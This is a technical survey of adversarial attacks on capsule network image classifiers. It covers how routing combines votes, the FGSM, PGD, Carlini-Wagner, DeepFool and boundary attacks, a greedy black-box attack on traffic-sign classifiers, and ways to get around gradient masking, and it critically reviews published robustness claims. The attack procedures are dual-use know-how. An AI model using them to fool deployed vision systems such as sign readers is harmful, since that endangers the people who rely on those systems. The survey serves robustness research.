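# Adversarial vulnerability of capsule networks: how perturbations corrupt the votes that routing combines

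## How a capsule network votes, and what it means to attack one

A capsule network is a neural network that classifies images by combining predictions from many small groups of neurons, called capsules. Each capsule outputs a vector, or in some versions a matrix, that describes one thing in the image (a pen stroke, say) and its properties, such as position, thickness and slant. Capsules in a lower layer predict the outputs of capsules in the layer above, and the network gives more weight to predictions that agree with one another. Researchers call these predictions votes, and each vote is a vector computed by a matrix multiplication.

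Most later work starts from the design that Sabour, Frosst and Hinton set out in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017) as an alternative to the convolutional network, the standard tool for image recognition. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the picture. It often then applies max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch and discards its exact position. Capsules are meant to keep that position, along with the other properties, as numbers in the vector. In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) reported that a second capsule design was harder to fool with deliberately altered images than a convolutional network. Other researchers then set out to test and explain this claim.

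### From pixels to votes

The 2017 network takes 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its first layer is an ordinary convolution that applies 256 filters of 9×9 pixels and produces 256 maps of 20×20 numbers. A second convolutional layer moves in steps of two and reduces these maps to a 6×6 grid with 256 numbers at each position. The network splits the numbers at each position into 32 groups of eight, called primary capsules. This gives 32×6×6 = 1,152 capsules, each an 8-dimensional vector u_i. Almost everything up to this point is standard convolution, so a change in the pixels reaches the capsules by the same route as in any convolutional network.

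Each primary capsule then casts one vote for each of the ten digits:

û_j|i = W_ij u_i

Here i numbers the primary capsules and j the classes. The matrix W_ij turns 8 numbers into 16, and each capsule-class pair has its own learned matrix. One image therefore yields 11,520 votes of 16 numbers each. The matrices account for about 1.5 million of the network's 6.8 million parameters, excluding a decoder that reconstructs the image during training.

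Later researchers kept this upper half and put a stronger convolutional network underneath. *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (Gu, Wu and Tresp, 2021) attacks a model of this kind built on ResNet18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. The model classifies small colour images from CIFAR10 (ten classes of animals and vehicles) and SVHN (digits from photographed house numbers). ResNet18 outputs 512 maps of 4×4, and the model divides the 512 values at each position into 64 groups of eight. Each group is a primary capsule, so there are 64×4×4 = 1,024 of them, and each produces a 16-dimensional vote for each of the 10 classes.

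Agreement between votes is meant to show that parts belong to the same object. Each matrix W_ij stores a fixed spatial relation between a part and a whole. Suppose a primary capsule holds the position and slant of a horizontal stroke. The right matrix converts these into the position and slant of the 7 that the stroke would belong to. A second capsule, holding the diagonal stroke, makes its own prediction about the same 7. The predictions coincide if the two strokes are parts of one digit, but unrelated marks are unlikely to match by chance across sixteen numbers. Hinton and colleagues call this "high-dimensional coincidence filtering". They also argue that when an object turns, the poses of its parts and of the whole change together, so the votes still agree.

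Training is not guaranteed to find these properties. Nobody assigns meanings to the eight numbers in a primary capsule, and training rewards correct classes regardless of what the matrices encode. There is some evidence that the output capsules do encode such properties. Sabour and colleagues changed single numbers in an output capsule, had the decoder redraw the digit, and found that one of the sixteen dimensions almost always controlled the digit's width, while others controlled features such as the length of a tail. The experiment doesn't show what the individual votes encode.

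### Routing

Dynamic routing sets the weight of each vote. It keeps a score b_ij, initially zero, for every pair of primary capsule i and class j, then repeats three steps.

1. It adds up the votes for each class, each vote multiplied by its coupling coefficient c_ij: s_j = Σ_i c_ij û_j|i. For each primary capsule the ten coefficients sum to 1, so in the first round every one of them is 0.1.
2. It squashes the sum to get the output capsule: v_j = g(s_j) = ‖s_j‖² / (1 + ‖s_j‖²) · s_j / ‖s_j‖. The function g keeps the direction of the vector and maps its length n to n²/(1+n²). A length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01, a length of 1 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes 0.9 and 10 becomes 0.99.
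3. It measures how well each vote agrees with the output capsule, adds the result to the score, b_ij ← b_ij + v_j · û_j|i, and converts the scores to new coefficients with a softmax: c_ij = exp(b_ij) / Σ_k exp(b_ik).

The squashed length is always below 1, so it can represent a probability. After the last routing round, the network picks the class with the longest output capsule.

In a made-up example, three primary capsules each cast one vote for class A and one for class B, and every vote is a two-dimensional vector of length 2. The votes for A are all (2, 0), while the votes for B are scattered at (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 2). Since all the votes have the same length, only agreement separates the classes.

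| Round | Weights of the three votes for A | Length of output capsule A | Length of output capsule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.86, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

Class A leads in the first round because its identical votes add up, while B's scattered votes partly cancel. Later rounds mostly take weight away from B. Each capsule divides a total weight of 1 between the classes, so whatever A gains, B loses. Capsules do not compete with each other for influence on a class.

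Two details of the procedure matter for an attacker. First, the agreement in step 3 is a scalar product, which grows with the length of the vote as well as with its alignment, so a perturbation can raise a vote's coefficient by lengthening the vote or by turning it. (Hinton and colleagues later described the 2017 measure as the cosine of an angle, but the published formula does not divide by length.) Second, the network computes the coefficients anew for each image instead of storing them as parameters. *Using dynamic routing to extract intermediate features for developing scalable capsule networks* (2019) explains that backpropagation, the usual training procedure, learns the matrices W_ij, while the routing scores start again from zero each time an image passes through. A perturbation that changes the votes therefore changes the coefficients too.

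Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds of routing. After long training, the scores changed by an average of 0.007 in the second round and by only about 0.00001 in the fifth, and networks with more rounds tended to overfit. One round amounts to no routing, because every vote keeps the same weight. Routing made little difference to accuracy on clean single digits, where the test error was 0.29% with one round and 0.25% with three, or 0.34% and 0.35% without the decoder. It helped more on pairs of heavily overlapping digits, where the network has to work out which strokes belong to which digit, and three rounds cut the error from 7.5% to 5.2%.

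Training uses a margin loss, which adds up one term for each class k:

L_k = T_k max(0, 0.9 − ‖v_k‖)² + 0.5 (1 − T_k) max(0, ‖v_k‖ − 0.1)²

T_k is 1 if the image shows class k and 0 otherwise. The loss penalizes the correct output capsule if it is shorter than 0.9 and any other output capsule if it is longer than 0.1. The factor 0.5 reduces the weight of the terms for absent classes, which would otherwise shrink every capsule early in training. When all the lengths are within these limits, the loss and its gradient are exactly zero. The toy network above reaches that state in the third round (0.97 and 0.04), so the gradient of this loss would give an attacker no direction in which to perturb the input.

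In the matrix capsules of Hinton and colleagues, a 4×4 pose matrix describes the entity and a separate number, the activation, gives the probability that it is present. A single vector therefore no longer has to encode both. Routing treats the votes as points and fits clusters to them with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method. A capsule becomes active when it receives a tight cluster of votes.

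### Attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an image x, designed to make the network misclassify x + δ even though the picture looks the same to a person. Researchers set a limit ε on the size of the perturbation in advance. Under the L∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few pixels may change a lot or many a little. With pixel values from 0 to 1, Gu and colleagues allowed an L∞ change of 0.031 on CIFAR10, about 8 of the 256 brightness levels, and 0.047 on SVHN, and an L2 change of 1.0 on both. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, and it is hard to interpret unless the attack and the limit are reported with it.

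*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain how such small changes can do harm. If a neuron adds up n inputs with weights of average size m, and an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by εmn. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so at ε = 0.031 the sum moves by about 95 times the average weight size, though no single pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum.

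Attacks differ in what the attacker knows and what the attacker is trying to achieve. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and parameters and can compute the gradient of any output with respect to the pixels. A black-box attacker lacks some or all of this information. In a transfer attack, a common black-box method, the attacker prepares images against a different network and relies on many of them fooling the target too. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, which is harder.

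Most white-box attacks search within the limit for the δ that makes the loss as large as possible. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one step. It computes the gradient and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, giving x + ε · sign(∇_x L).

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced the basic iterative method (BIM) in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). It takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and clips every pixel to within ε of its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same, but it starts from a random point within the same limit and can restart from others. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library for running such attacks, implements BIM as PGD under the L∞ norm without the random start.

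Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established PGD as the default test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better perturbations. The networks in that experiment had no routing loop, so the result may not hold for capsule networks.

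Two other attacks search for the smallest change that works. The L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimises ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f falls to zero once the target class has the highest logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability). It uses the smallest constant c it can find for which the attack succeeds. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), is untargeted. It approximates the network near the image by a linear classifier, uses a formula to find the nearest class boundary, steps to it, and repeats until the predicted class changes.

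These attacks are designed for logits, but a capsule network outputs a length for each class. Gu and colleagues therefore use log ‖v_j‖ as the logit of class j and apply the usual cross-entropy loss. This loss equals the negative logarithm of the true class's share of the total length. Unlike the margin loss, it does not become flat once the true class's length exceeds 0.9 and the other lengths fall below 0.1. FGSM, PGD and the other attacks can then run on a capsule network without modification, with gradients passing backwards through every round of routing.

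### Gradient masking

An attack may fail because no adversarial image exists within the limit. It may also fail when many exist, because the gradient was useless for finding them. Researchers call the second case gradient masking, or gradient obfuscation. A network that masks its gradients scores well against FGSM or PGD but is still easy to fool with some other method.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) is the usual reference on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues credit that term to earlier work by Papernot and colleagues, and use "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence's design necessarily causes the masking. They identify several causes. Operations that have no derivative, or that are numerically unstable, leave the gradient missing or wrong. Randomness inside the network makes each gradient a noisy sample. A computation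 that repeatedly feeds its output back in as input is equivalent, when unrolled, to an extremely deep network, in which gradients can shrink towards zero or explode. Dynamic routing also loops in this way, but for only three rounds, so the resemblance is a reason to check for masking and doesn't prove that it occurs.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The paper on matrix capsules appeared at the same conference but was not among the nine.

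A classic sign of misleading gradients is a network that withstands one-step attacks but falls to many-step ones. Many-step attacks do better against almost any network, so a gap alone is weak evidence. The suspicious pattern is near-immunity to FGSM, a one-step attack, together with collapse under PGD, a many-step one. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed how this happens in networks that train on one-step adversarial images. Such a network can lower its training loss by making the loss surface bend sharply right around each image, so that the first gradient points in an unhelpful direction. In the paper's example, a version of the Inception v3 image classifier, the gradient was larger on average than in the undefended network (0.17 against 0.10), so looking for zeros in the gradient would have missed the problem.

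The other classic sign is a transfer attack that beats a white-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if perturbations made on another network work better than ones computed from the network's own gradients, those gradients are misleading. In the same network, Tramèr and colleagues found an error rate of 26.6% under one-step perturbations from its own gradients and 36.3% under perturbations made on Inception v4, an undefended network.

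The checklist from Athalye and colleagues includes the transfer sign but reverses the first sign, listing one-step attacks that do better than iterative ones. The two patterns are compatible. If the gradient is bad at the image itself but better a short distance away, a single step fails and many steps recover. If the loss surface has many local optima, small steps get stuck where one large step gets past them. The list also has three other checks: an attack with no limit on the perturbation should reach 100% success, a larger limit should always help the attacker, and random sampling should not find adversarial images where gradient attacks found none.

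A defence can pass all of these checks and still mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) tested a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. Under ordinary PGD, the noise raised the accuracy of a ResNet50 from 65.4% to 70.3%. When the attack averaged its gradient over 25 samples of the noise, accuracy fell to 62.7%, lower than without the defence. Masking can also occur in networks that have no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports gradients of exactly zero in ordinarily trained convolutional networks that read ballot images, and traces them to the limited precision of computer arithmetic when a network's confidence in its answer is close to 100%.

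Researchers still rely on much the same tests. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, finds that white-box attacks succeed while transfer attacks fail, and counts this as evidence against masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs alone. It finds SPSA weaker than PGD on all but one kind of model, so it flags that one as masked.

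If gradient masking is present, an attacker can often get around it. Athalye and colleagues run the network unchanged in the forward pass, then replace the component that masks the gradient with a simpler, similar function in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still gives a usable direction, though the attack may need more steps. In a capsule network, the component to replace would be the routing loop.

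## Comparisons of capsule and convolutional networks under the same attacks

Since late 2017, researchers have tested whether capsule networks resist attacks by running the same attack on a capsule network and a convolutional network and seeing which fails first. The most prominent early result favoured capsules by a wide margin, although a test less favourable to them appeared at about the same time. Papers were still repeating the favourable result in 2021.

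### The result on toy photographs

Hinton and colleagues tested their matrix capsules, which use EM routing, on smallNORB, a dataset of greyscale stereo photographs of toy aeroplanes, cars, trucks, humans and animals. The toys are all painted matte green so that a network can tell them apart only by shape. The camera recorded each toy from 18 directions and 9 heights under 6 kinds of lighting. The toys in the test set do not appear in the training set.

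The baseline was a convolutional network with two convolutional layers and 4.2 million parameters, chosen through an extensive search over filter sizes, numbers of channels and learning rates. The capsule network had 310,000 parameters but still had a lower error rate on clean images (1.8% against 5.2%).

Hinton and colleagues relied mainly on FGSM, which suits a comparison between networks whose gradients differ greatly in size. A small ε reduced the baseline's accuracy much more than the capsule network's. Under untargeted FGSM, the capsule network's accuracy never dropped below 20%, the chance level for five classes, while the baseline's fell well below chance at an ε of 0.2. The training images had unit variance, so this ε may not be comparable with limits on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. Targeted FGSM, averaged over the five possible targets, also succeeded less often against the capsule network,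 and BIM produced the same ranking. In their abstract, Hinton and colleagues claimed "far more resistance" to white-box attacks.

They knew that a faulty gradient could produce the same result, so they checked for one in two ways. The capsule network's gradient contained a smaller share of exact zeros than the baseline's. Its magnitude was lower, but only by a factor of about a hundred, compared with sixteen orders of magnitude in an earlier case where numerical instability had made a network look robust. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so this difference in magnitude should not weaken the attack.

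These checks rule out a gradient that has numerically vanished, but not one of normal size that points in an unhelpful direction, as in the Inception v3 example from Tramèr and colleagues. The 20% accuracy floor is a reason to suspect a misdirected gradient. An attack with a useful gradient can push accuracy below chance, and FGSM pushed the baseline's accuracy far below it. Noise strong enough to hide the toy would also leave a five-class network at about 20%, so the floor is compatible with a gradient that gave the attack no useful direction.

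In a third test, Hinton and colleagues made adversarial images on one convolutional network and tried them on the capsule network and a second convolutional network. The capsule network did not do noticeably better than the second convolutional network. If its class boundaries lay further from the images, one would expect these borrowed perturbations to fool it less often. Hinton and colleagues gave no figures, so readers cannot tell whether the borrowed perturbations worked better than ones made with the capsule network's own gradients, which would have been a clear sign of gradient masking.

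The floor did not hold in other experiments. *Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules* (Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez, 2018) mainly proposes a new routing rule, but it also reports attacks on the two standard kinds of capsule network on smallNORB. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

| Routing | Attack | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
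|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | FGSM | 83.1 | 28.4 | 15.3 | 14.4 |
| EM | PGD | 83.1 | 7.1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Dynamic | FGSM | 89.8 | 35.4 | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| Dynamic | PGD | 89.8 | 21.0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With EM routing, even FGSM reduced accuracy to below 20%, and PGD reduced it to zero. This is not a replication, because Peer and colleagues used another implementation, smaller images and no data augmentation, and their EM network was much less accurate to begin with. Perturbations with an ε of 0.3 or 0.5 are also very visible, and most undefended networks would fail at that size. Still, the results show that EM routing alone does not guarantee at least chance-level accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, their EM network's accuracy under FGSM rose from 2.0% to 7.2% as ε grew from 0.1 to 0.5, while its accuracy under PGD was 0% throughout. FGSM always takes the full step,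 so with a large ε it can overshoot adversarial images that lie closer to the original.

### Why capsules seemed likely to resist

Hinton and colleagues did not explain the robustness they measured, but a difference they stress elsewhere in the paper could plausibly account for it. An ordinary neuron compares its input with one stored set of weights, whereas a capsule needs votes that agree. An attacker would therefore apparently have to make many votes agree to activate the wrong capsule, which is harder than shifting one large weighted sum.

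The weakness in this argument is that the votes all depend on the same pixels, so they are not independent. An attacker who follows the gradient can change thousands of votes at once, and the gradient reflects how routing combines them. The attacker may therefore produce agreement quite easily, even where it would be very unlikely by chance.

Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, offered a second reason. Earlier work had found adversarial images for networks with random weights, so learning could not be the cause. Frosst and colleagues concluded that convolutional architectures are "inherently fragile" and that a different architecture might not be. But whatever makes convolutional layers fragile also affects the convolutional layers at the bottom of a capsule network. They described capsule networks as more robust than convolutional networks to white-box attacks but equally weak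 against black-box ones. They treated the black-box weakness as a shortcoming to repair, and proposed detecting adversarial images by their poor reconstructions.

A third, looser reason for using capsules as a defence was that they are "more biologically inspired" than convolutional networks, as Gu and colleagues recalled in 2021. These perturbations do not fool people, so they might not fool a network closer to human vision either. None of these three arguments establishes how large the advantage should be or which attacks it should hold against.

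### An early test on digits

In November 2017, while the matrix capsules paper was still under review, the programmer Jaesik Yoon posted code and results for attacks on the 2017 dynamic-routing capsule network, tested on MNIST. Ecosyste.ms' *Tensorflow Implementation of Adversarial Attack to Capsule Networks* preserves a copy. The baseline had three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and both networks classified about 99% of clean digits correctly. The table gives their accuracy in percent under FGSM and under BIM with up to five steps. The perturbation limits appear to be brightness levels out of 255.

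| Limit | Convolutional, FGSM | Capsule, FGSM | Convolutional, BIM | Capsule, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.6 | 94.2 | 97.4 | 93.6 |
| 20 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 91.5 | 80.0 |
| 30 | 82.6 | 78.5 | 80.7 | 64.7 |
| 40 | 68.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 51.7 |
| 50 | 52.9 | 72.1 | 62.3 | 42.3 |

Under FGSM, the capsule network is less accurate than the convolutional network at small perturbation limits and more accurate from 35 upwards. Under BIM, it is less accurate at every limit, so testing only FGSM with large perturbations would have made capsules look robust. At a limit of 50, the capsule network's accuracy is 72.1% under FGSM, which takes one step, but 42.3% under BIM, which takes several, so the single step evidently missed many adversarial images.

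Yoon also ran two attacks that push the image towards the class the network scores lowest. The capsule network did worse in the one-step version at the largest limit (43.1% against 51.1%) and better in the iterated version (73.3% against 55.0%). This is the opposite of the pattern in the table. Which network did better therefore depended on the attack and the limit.

None of these attacks was strong. At a limit of 50, five steps of BIM left the baseline with 62.3% accuracy, while a single FGSM step reduced it to 52.9%, so BIM was clearly not finding the worst perturbation. Yoon concluded only that capsule networks are not free from adversarial attack, which the data support.

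### Four attacks on four datasets

Michels, Uelwer and colleagues made the first broad comparison in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They trained convolutional networks and capsule networks with dynamic routing on four datasets, and matched each pair closely in clean accuracy. The convolutional and capsule networks scored 99.39% and 99.40% respectively on MNIST, 92.90% and 92.65% on Fashion-MNIST, 92.57% and 92.35% on SVHN, and 88.22% and 88.21% on CIFAR10. Hinton and colleagues had stopped their capsule network's training early to match the two networks for a test on unfamiliar camera angles, but they reported no such matching for their attacks.

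Michels and colleagues set no limit on the size of the perturbation. They ran each attack until it succeeded and measured the perturbation's average Euclidean length, so a larger average means the network is harder to fool with that attack. Two of the attacks were DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which they aimed at a random wrong class.

The third was the boundary attack, a black-box method that needs only the predicted class. It starts from a noisy image that the network misclassifies and moves along the class boundary towards the original, keeping the image misclassified. The fourth searched for a universal perturbation, a single change that makes the network misclassify many images. It repeatedly takes a batch of images that the network still classifies correctly, computes an FGSM perturbation for each, and adds the average to the running total. It stops when accuracy falls below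 50%.

In each cell of the table, the first number is for the convolutional network and the second for the capsule network.

| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner | Boundary | DeepFool | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 / 1.82 | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.07 / 2.02 | 6.71 / 11.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 2.61 / 5.31 |
| SVHN | 0.67 / 0.60 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 2.46 / 8.59 |
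| CIFAR10 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 1.38 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 2.45 / 2.70 |

The paper's results are mixed, although its abstract says that capsule networks "can be fooled as easily as convolutional neural networks". The capsule network was harder to fool in nine of the sixteen comparisons, and DeepFool needed almost twice as large a change on capsules for three of the four datasets. The paper names as its main result that the Carlini–Wagner attack needs smaller changes on capsules. This is clear on CIFAR10 and slight on SVHN, but Fashion-MNIST is effectively a tie, since the averages differ by 0.01 and the paper gives no spread. On MNIST, the attack needed a 30% larger change on the capsule network. The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its abstract and says that it is hard to decide which kind of network is more vulnerable.

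DeepFool probably worked poorly on the capsule networks. It is untargeted, while the Carlini–Wagner attack had to reach a randomly chosen class, which can never require a smaller perturbation than reaching the nearest one. On the convolutional networks, DeepFool found smaller perturbations than Carlini–Wagner for all four datasets. On the capsule networks, it found larger ones for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, so it must often have missed the nearest boundary. The boundary attack's results also support this. That attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. It needed smaller perturbations on the capsule networks than on the convolutional networks for every dataset except MNIST, where it needed 6% larger ones.

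The capsule networks may still have been harder to fool on some datasets. The smallest average perturbation achieved by any attack was larger for the capsule network than for the convolutional network on MNIST (1.82 against 1.07), Fashion-MNIST (0.50 against 0.31) and SVHN (0.60 against 0.41), but smaller on CIFAR10 (0.16 against 0.23). However, on the first three datasets, the capsule figures come from a targeted attack and the convolutional figures from an untargeted one. An untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack on the capsule networks would probably have narrowed the difference, perhaps to nothing.

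Capsule networks did worst on CIFAR10, but the one tested there also had a different architecture, with three convolutional capsule layers and an extra "none of the above" category for votes that fit no class. The drop could come from the harder images or from these changes.

Michels and colleagues then tested the adversarial images made for each network on the other, and few worked. Boundary-attack images fooled the other network in 8.8% to 26.1% of cases, DeepFool images in 0.9% to 14.1%, and Carlini–Wagner images in 0.8% to 3.8%, where success meant producing the chosen target class. These three attacks search for the smallest change that fools one network, so their images lie just across that network's decision boundary. Such images can easily fail on a network with a different boundary, so the low rates are weak evidence about how robust either network is.

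Universal perturbations transferred better. According to the paper, the small ones computed on convolutional networks worked well on capsule networks, while the larger ones computed on capsule networks worked less well on convolutional networks. On SVHN, perturbations from the convolutional network with an average length of 2.46 cut the capsule network's accuracy to roughly half or lower. (The transfer results are labeled ambiguously, but every reading gives a figure in this range.) The same attack needed an average length of 8.59 to reduce accuracy that far when it used the capsule network's own gradients. A white-box attack that does so much worse than a transferred perturbation is a common sign of gradient masking, at least for the one-step gradients that this attack uses. Michels and colleagues did not draw this conclusion, but it makes the large universal perturbations they report for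 capsule networks poor evidence of robustness.

### Traffic signs

*CapsAttacks* (Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues, 2019) compared a three-layer capsule network with two convolutional networks on a more applied benchmark, German traffic signs in 43 classes. The 5-layer LeNet classified 91.3% of clean images correctly, and the 9-layer VGGNet 97.7%. *SeVuC* (Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues, 2023), a journal paper that extends the work, gives the capsule network's clean accuracy as 97.6%.

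Their attack is black-box, meaning that the attacker sees only the image and the probabilities the network assigns to the classes. It is also greedy, meaning that each round makes whichever changes help most at that moment.

1. In each colour channel, the attack selects the 100 pixels with the highest standard deviation, a measure of local variation, because people are less likely to notice changes in busy parts of a picture.
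2. It computes the gap between the probability of the target class and the highest probability among the other classes.
3. For every selected pixel, it tests whether adding or subtracting a little brightness improves the gap more, and multiplies the improvement by the pixel's standard deviation.
4. It changes the 20 values with the highest scores, each by 10% of the maximum pixel value.

The rounds continue until the total change exceeds a limit meant to represent what a person would notice. Each change is divided by its pixel's standard deviation before being added to the total, so a change in a busy area counts for less.

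Marchisio and colleagues report detailed results for two images. The first is a 120 km/h speed sign, for which they set the attack's limit at 520. The target was the class with the second-highest probability, which was a different sign for each network.

| Network | Probability of the predicted class | Probability of the target | Rounds until misclassified | Rounds until over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
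| Capsule network | 0.037 | 0.030 | 13 | 16 |
| VGGNet | 0.976 | 0.021 | 9 | 3 |
| LeNet | 0.672 | 0.178 | 6 | 13 |

The attack fooled the capsule network and LeNet before the change became too visible, but fooled VGGNet only after that point. From this and the second image, Marchisio and colleagues concluded that the capsule network is more robust than LeNet and slightly less robust than VGGNet. Yet the attack took 9 rounds to fool VGGNet and 13 to fool the capsule network, and every round changes the same number of values by the same amount. VGGNet ranks higher only because the attack had to change more conspicuous pixels to fool it.

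The result depended on the target class as well as the network. When the attack aimed at the capsule network's fifth most likely class, it exceeded the limit after 12 rounds without success. On the second image, a sign warning of children crossing, the attack exceeded a limit of 250 after 5 rounds and fooled the capsule network only after 21, with very visible changes. VGGNet also still classified that image correctly when the attack passed the limit. LeNet had misclassified the sign before any attack. These results show that the attack can work on a capsule network, but two images are far too few to rank three architectures.

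The capsule network's probability of 0.037 is barely above the 0.023 that each of the 43 classes would get from pure guessing. Marchisio and colleagues saw this low confidence as a serious weakness, and in 2023 they suggested that capsule and convolutional networks are calibrated differently. A simpler explanation may be the way capsule lengths are converted into probabilities, which is necessary because the lengths do not add up to 1. If a softmax does this, even a perfect output, with length 1 for one class and 0 for the other 42, gives that class a probability of only e/(e + 42), or about 0.061. All the capsule probabilities reported for traffic signs are below that ceiling. Under the same assumption, 0.037 and 0.030 correspond to lengths that differ by about 0.22, so the capsule network would have been unsure about this sign, but much less so than it appears from the raw probabilities.

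The 2023 paper adds DeepCaps, an 18-layer capsule network, and compares it on CIFAR10 with ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network. The two had almost equal accuracy on clean images, at 91.52% and 91.48%, and Marchisio and colleagues found DeepCaps more robust on this dataset.

### Baselines, attacks and logits

At best, such a comparison measures how much change one attack needs to fool each of two trained networks. A successful attack proves that an adversarial image exists at that distance, but a failed attack does not put a lower bound on robustness, because a better attack might succeed. For example, the survey *Learning with Capsules* (2022) describes a result from Gu and colleagues in which a capsule network kept 17.3% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR10, compared with 0% for convolutional networks. The capsule network's accuracy fell to 4.83% when the attack targeted the votes.

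The choice of baseline matters too. The convolutional network that Hinton and colleagues attacked had a 5.2% error rate on clean smallNORB images, while the best published convolutional network had reached 2.56%, with the help of extra input images and distortions. Hinton and colleagues didn't test whether a better baseline would have resisted FGSM longer. Dataset and model size can also reverse a ranking, as happened with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, another alternative architecture, which learns the functions on its connections instead of single weights. In *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024), convolutional versions of these networks mostly beat ordinary convolutional networks under black-box attacks on MNIST, CIFAR10 and SVHN, but among large models on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, the ordinary networks were significantly more robust.

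Recent claims of capsule robustness need the same scrutiny. *CapsFake* (2025) presents a capsule-based detector of images altered with an AI editing tool. The detector's recall, the share of altered images that it catches, was 100% under FGSM and 96.82% under PGD, which the paper attributes to the capsule architecture. In the same test, a rival detector's recall fell from 94.28% to 15.33% under FGSM but only to 51.03% under PGD. PGD should be the stronger attack, so its settings were probably too weak to show what a determined attacker could do. A detector based on image frequencies, with no capsules, also lost little recall. Recall also doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every image as altered would score 100%.

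The strength of an attack on a capsule network also depends on how the researcher turns capsule lengths into logits. Michels and colleagues used Z = arctanh(2F − 1), which equals ½ ln(F/(1 − F)), where F is the length of an output capsule. If n is the length of the weighted sum of votes before squashing, then F/(1 − F) = n² and Z = ln n, so the formula undoes the squashing. Gu and colleagues used log F, which does not undo it and becomes almost flat when n is large. A small change in n moves Z 5 times as much as log F at n = 3, and about 50 times as much at n = 10.

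Both kinds of logit rank the classes in the same order, so the network makes the same predictions and has the same adversarial images with either one. The choice of logit affects only how the attack searches for those images. With log F, the gradient through a long, correct capsule nearly disappears, so the attack has to work mainly by lengthening the wrong capsules. Two researchers could therefore run PGD on the same capsule network with the same limit and report different robust accuracies.

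Even a fair comparison with a strong attack would not show why one network did better. *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network* (2021) lists five differences between the standard capsule design and an ordinary convolutional network: a separate transformation matrix for each vote, dynamic routing, squashing, the margin loss, and the sub-network that reconstructs the image. Any of them could make the network more robust, or only make adversarial examples harder for the attack to find. Matching the networks' clean accuracy, as Michels and colleagues did, does not separate their effects.

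## Mathematical analysis: how routing passes on a change in the votes

The formulas of the 2017 design limit how an attack can succeed, whatever values training gives the matrices W_ij. Derivations below without a cited source are new to this report and follow from those formulas. They show how a given change in the votes affects routing, but not which changes an attacker can produce by slightly altering the pixels.

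### The length of an output capsule

Squashing keeps lengths in the same order, so the network picks the class with the longest weighted sum s_j. Taking the scalar product of s_j = Σ_i c_ij û_j|i with s_j itself, then dividing by ‖s_j‖, gives an exact identity:

‖s_j‖ = Σ_i c_ij ‖û_j|i‖ cos(û_j|i, s_j)

Each vote contributes its weight times its length times the cosine of its angle to the sum, and these contributions add up to the sum's length. An attacker can therefore shorten a class's sum only by lowering the weights of its votes, shortening the votes or turning them away from the sum. A vote at 60° to the sum contributes half its weighted length, one at 90° contributes nothing, and one beyond 90° subtracts from the sum's length.

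The cosines are not independent, because s_j is the sum of the weighted votes. If every cosine were zero, s_j would have length zero. So when most votes are at right angles to an output capsule, either the capsule is short or a few votes supply nearly all its length. This constraint affects how to interpret the cosine distributions that Gu and colleagues measured in an attacked network.

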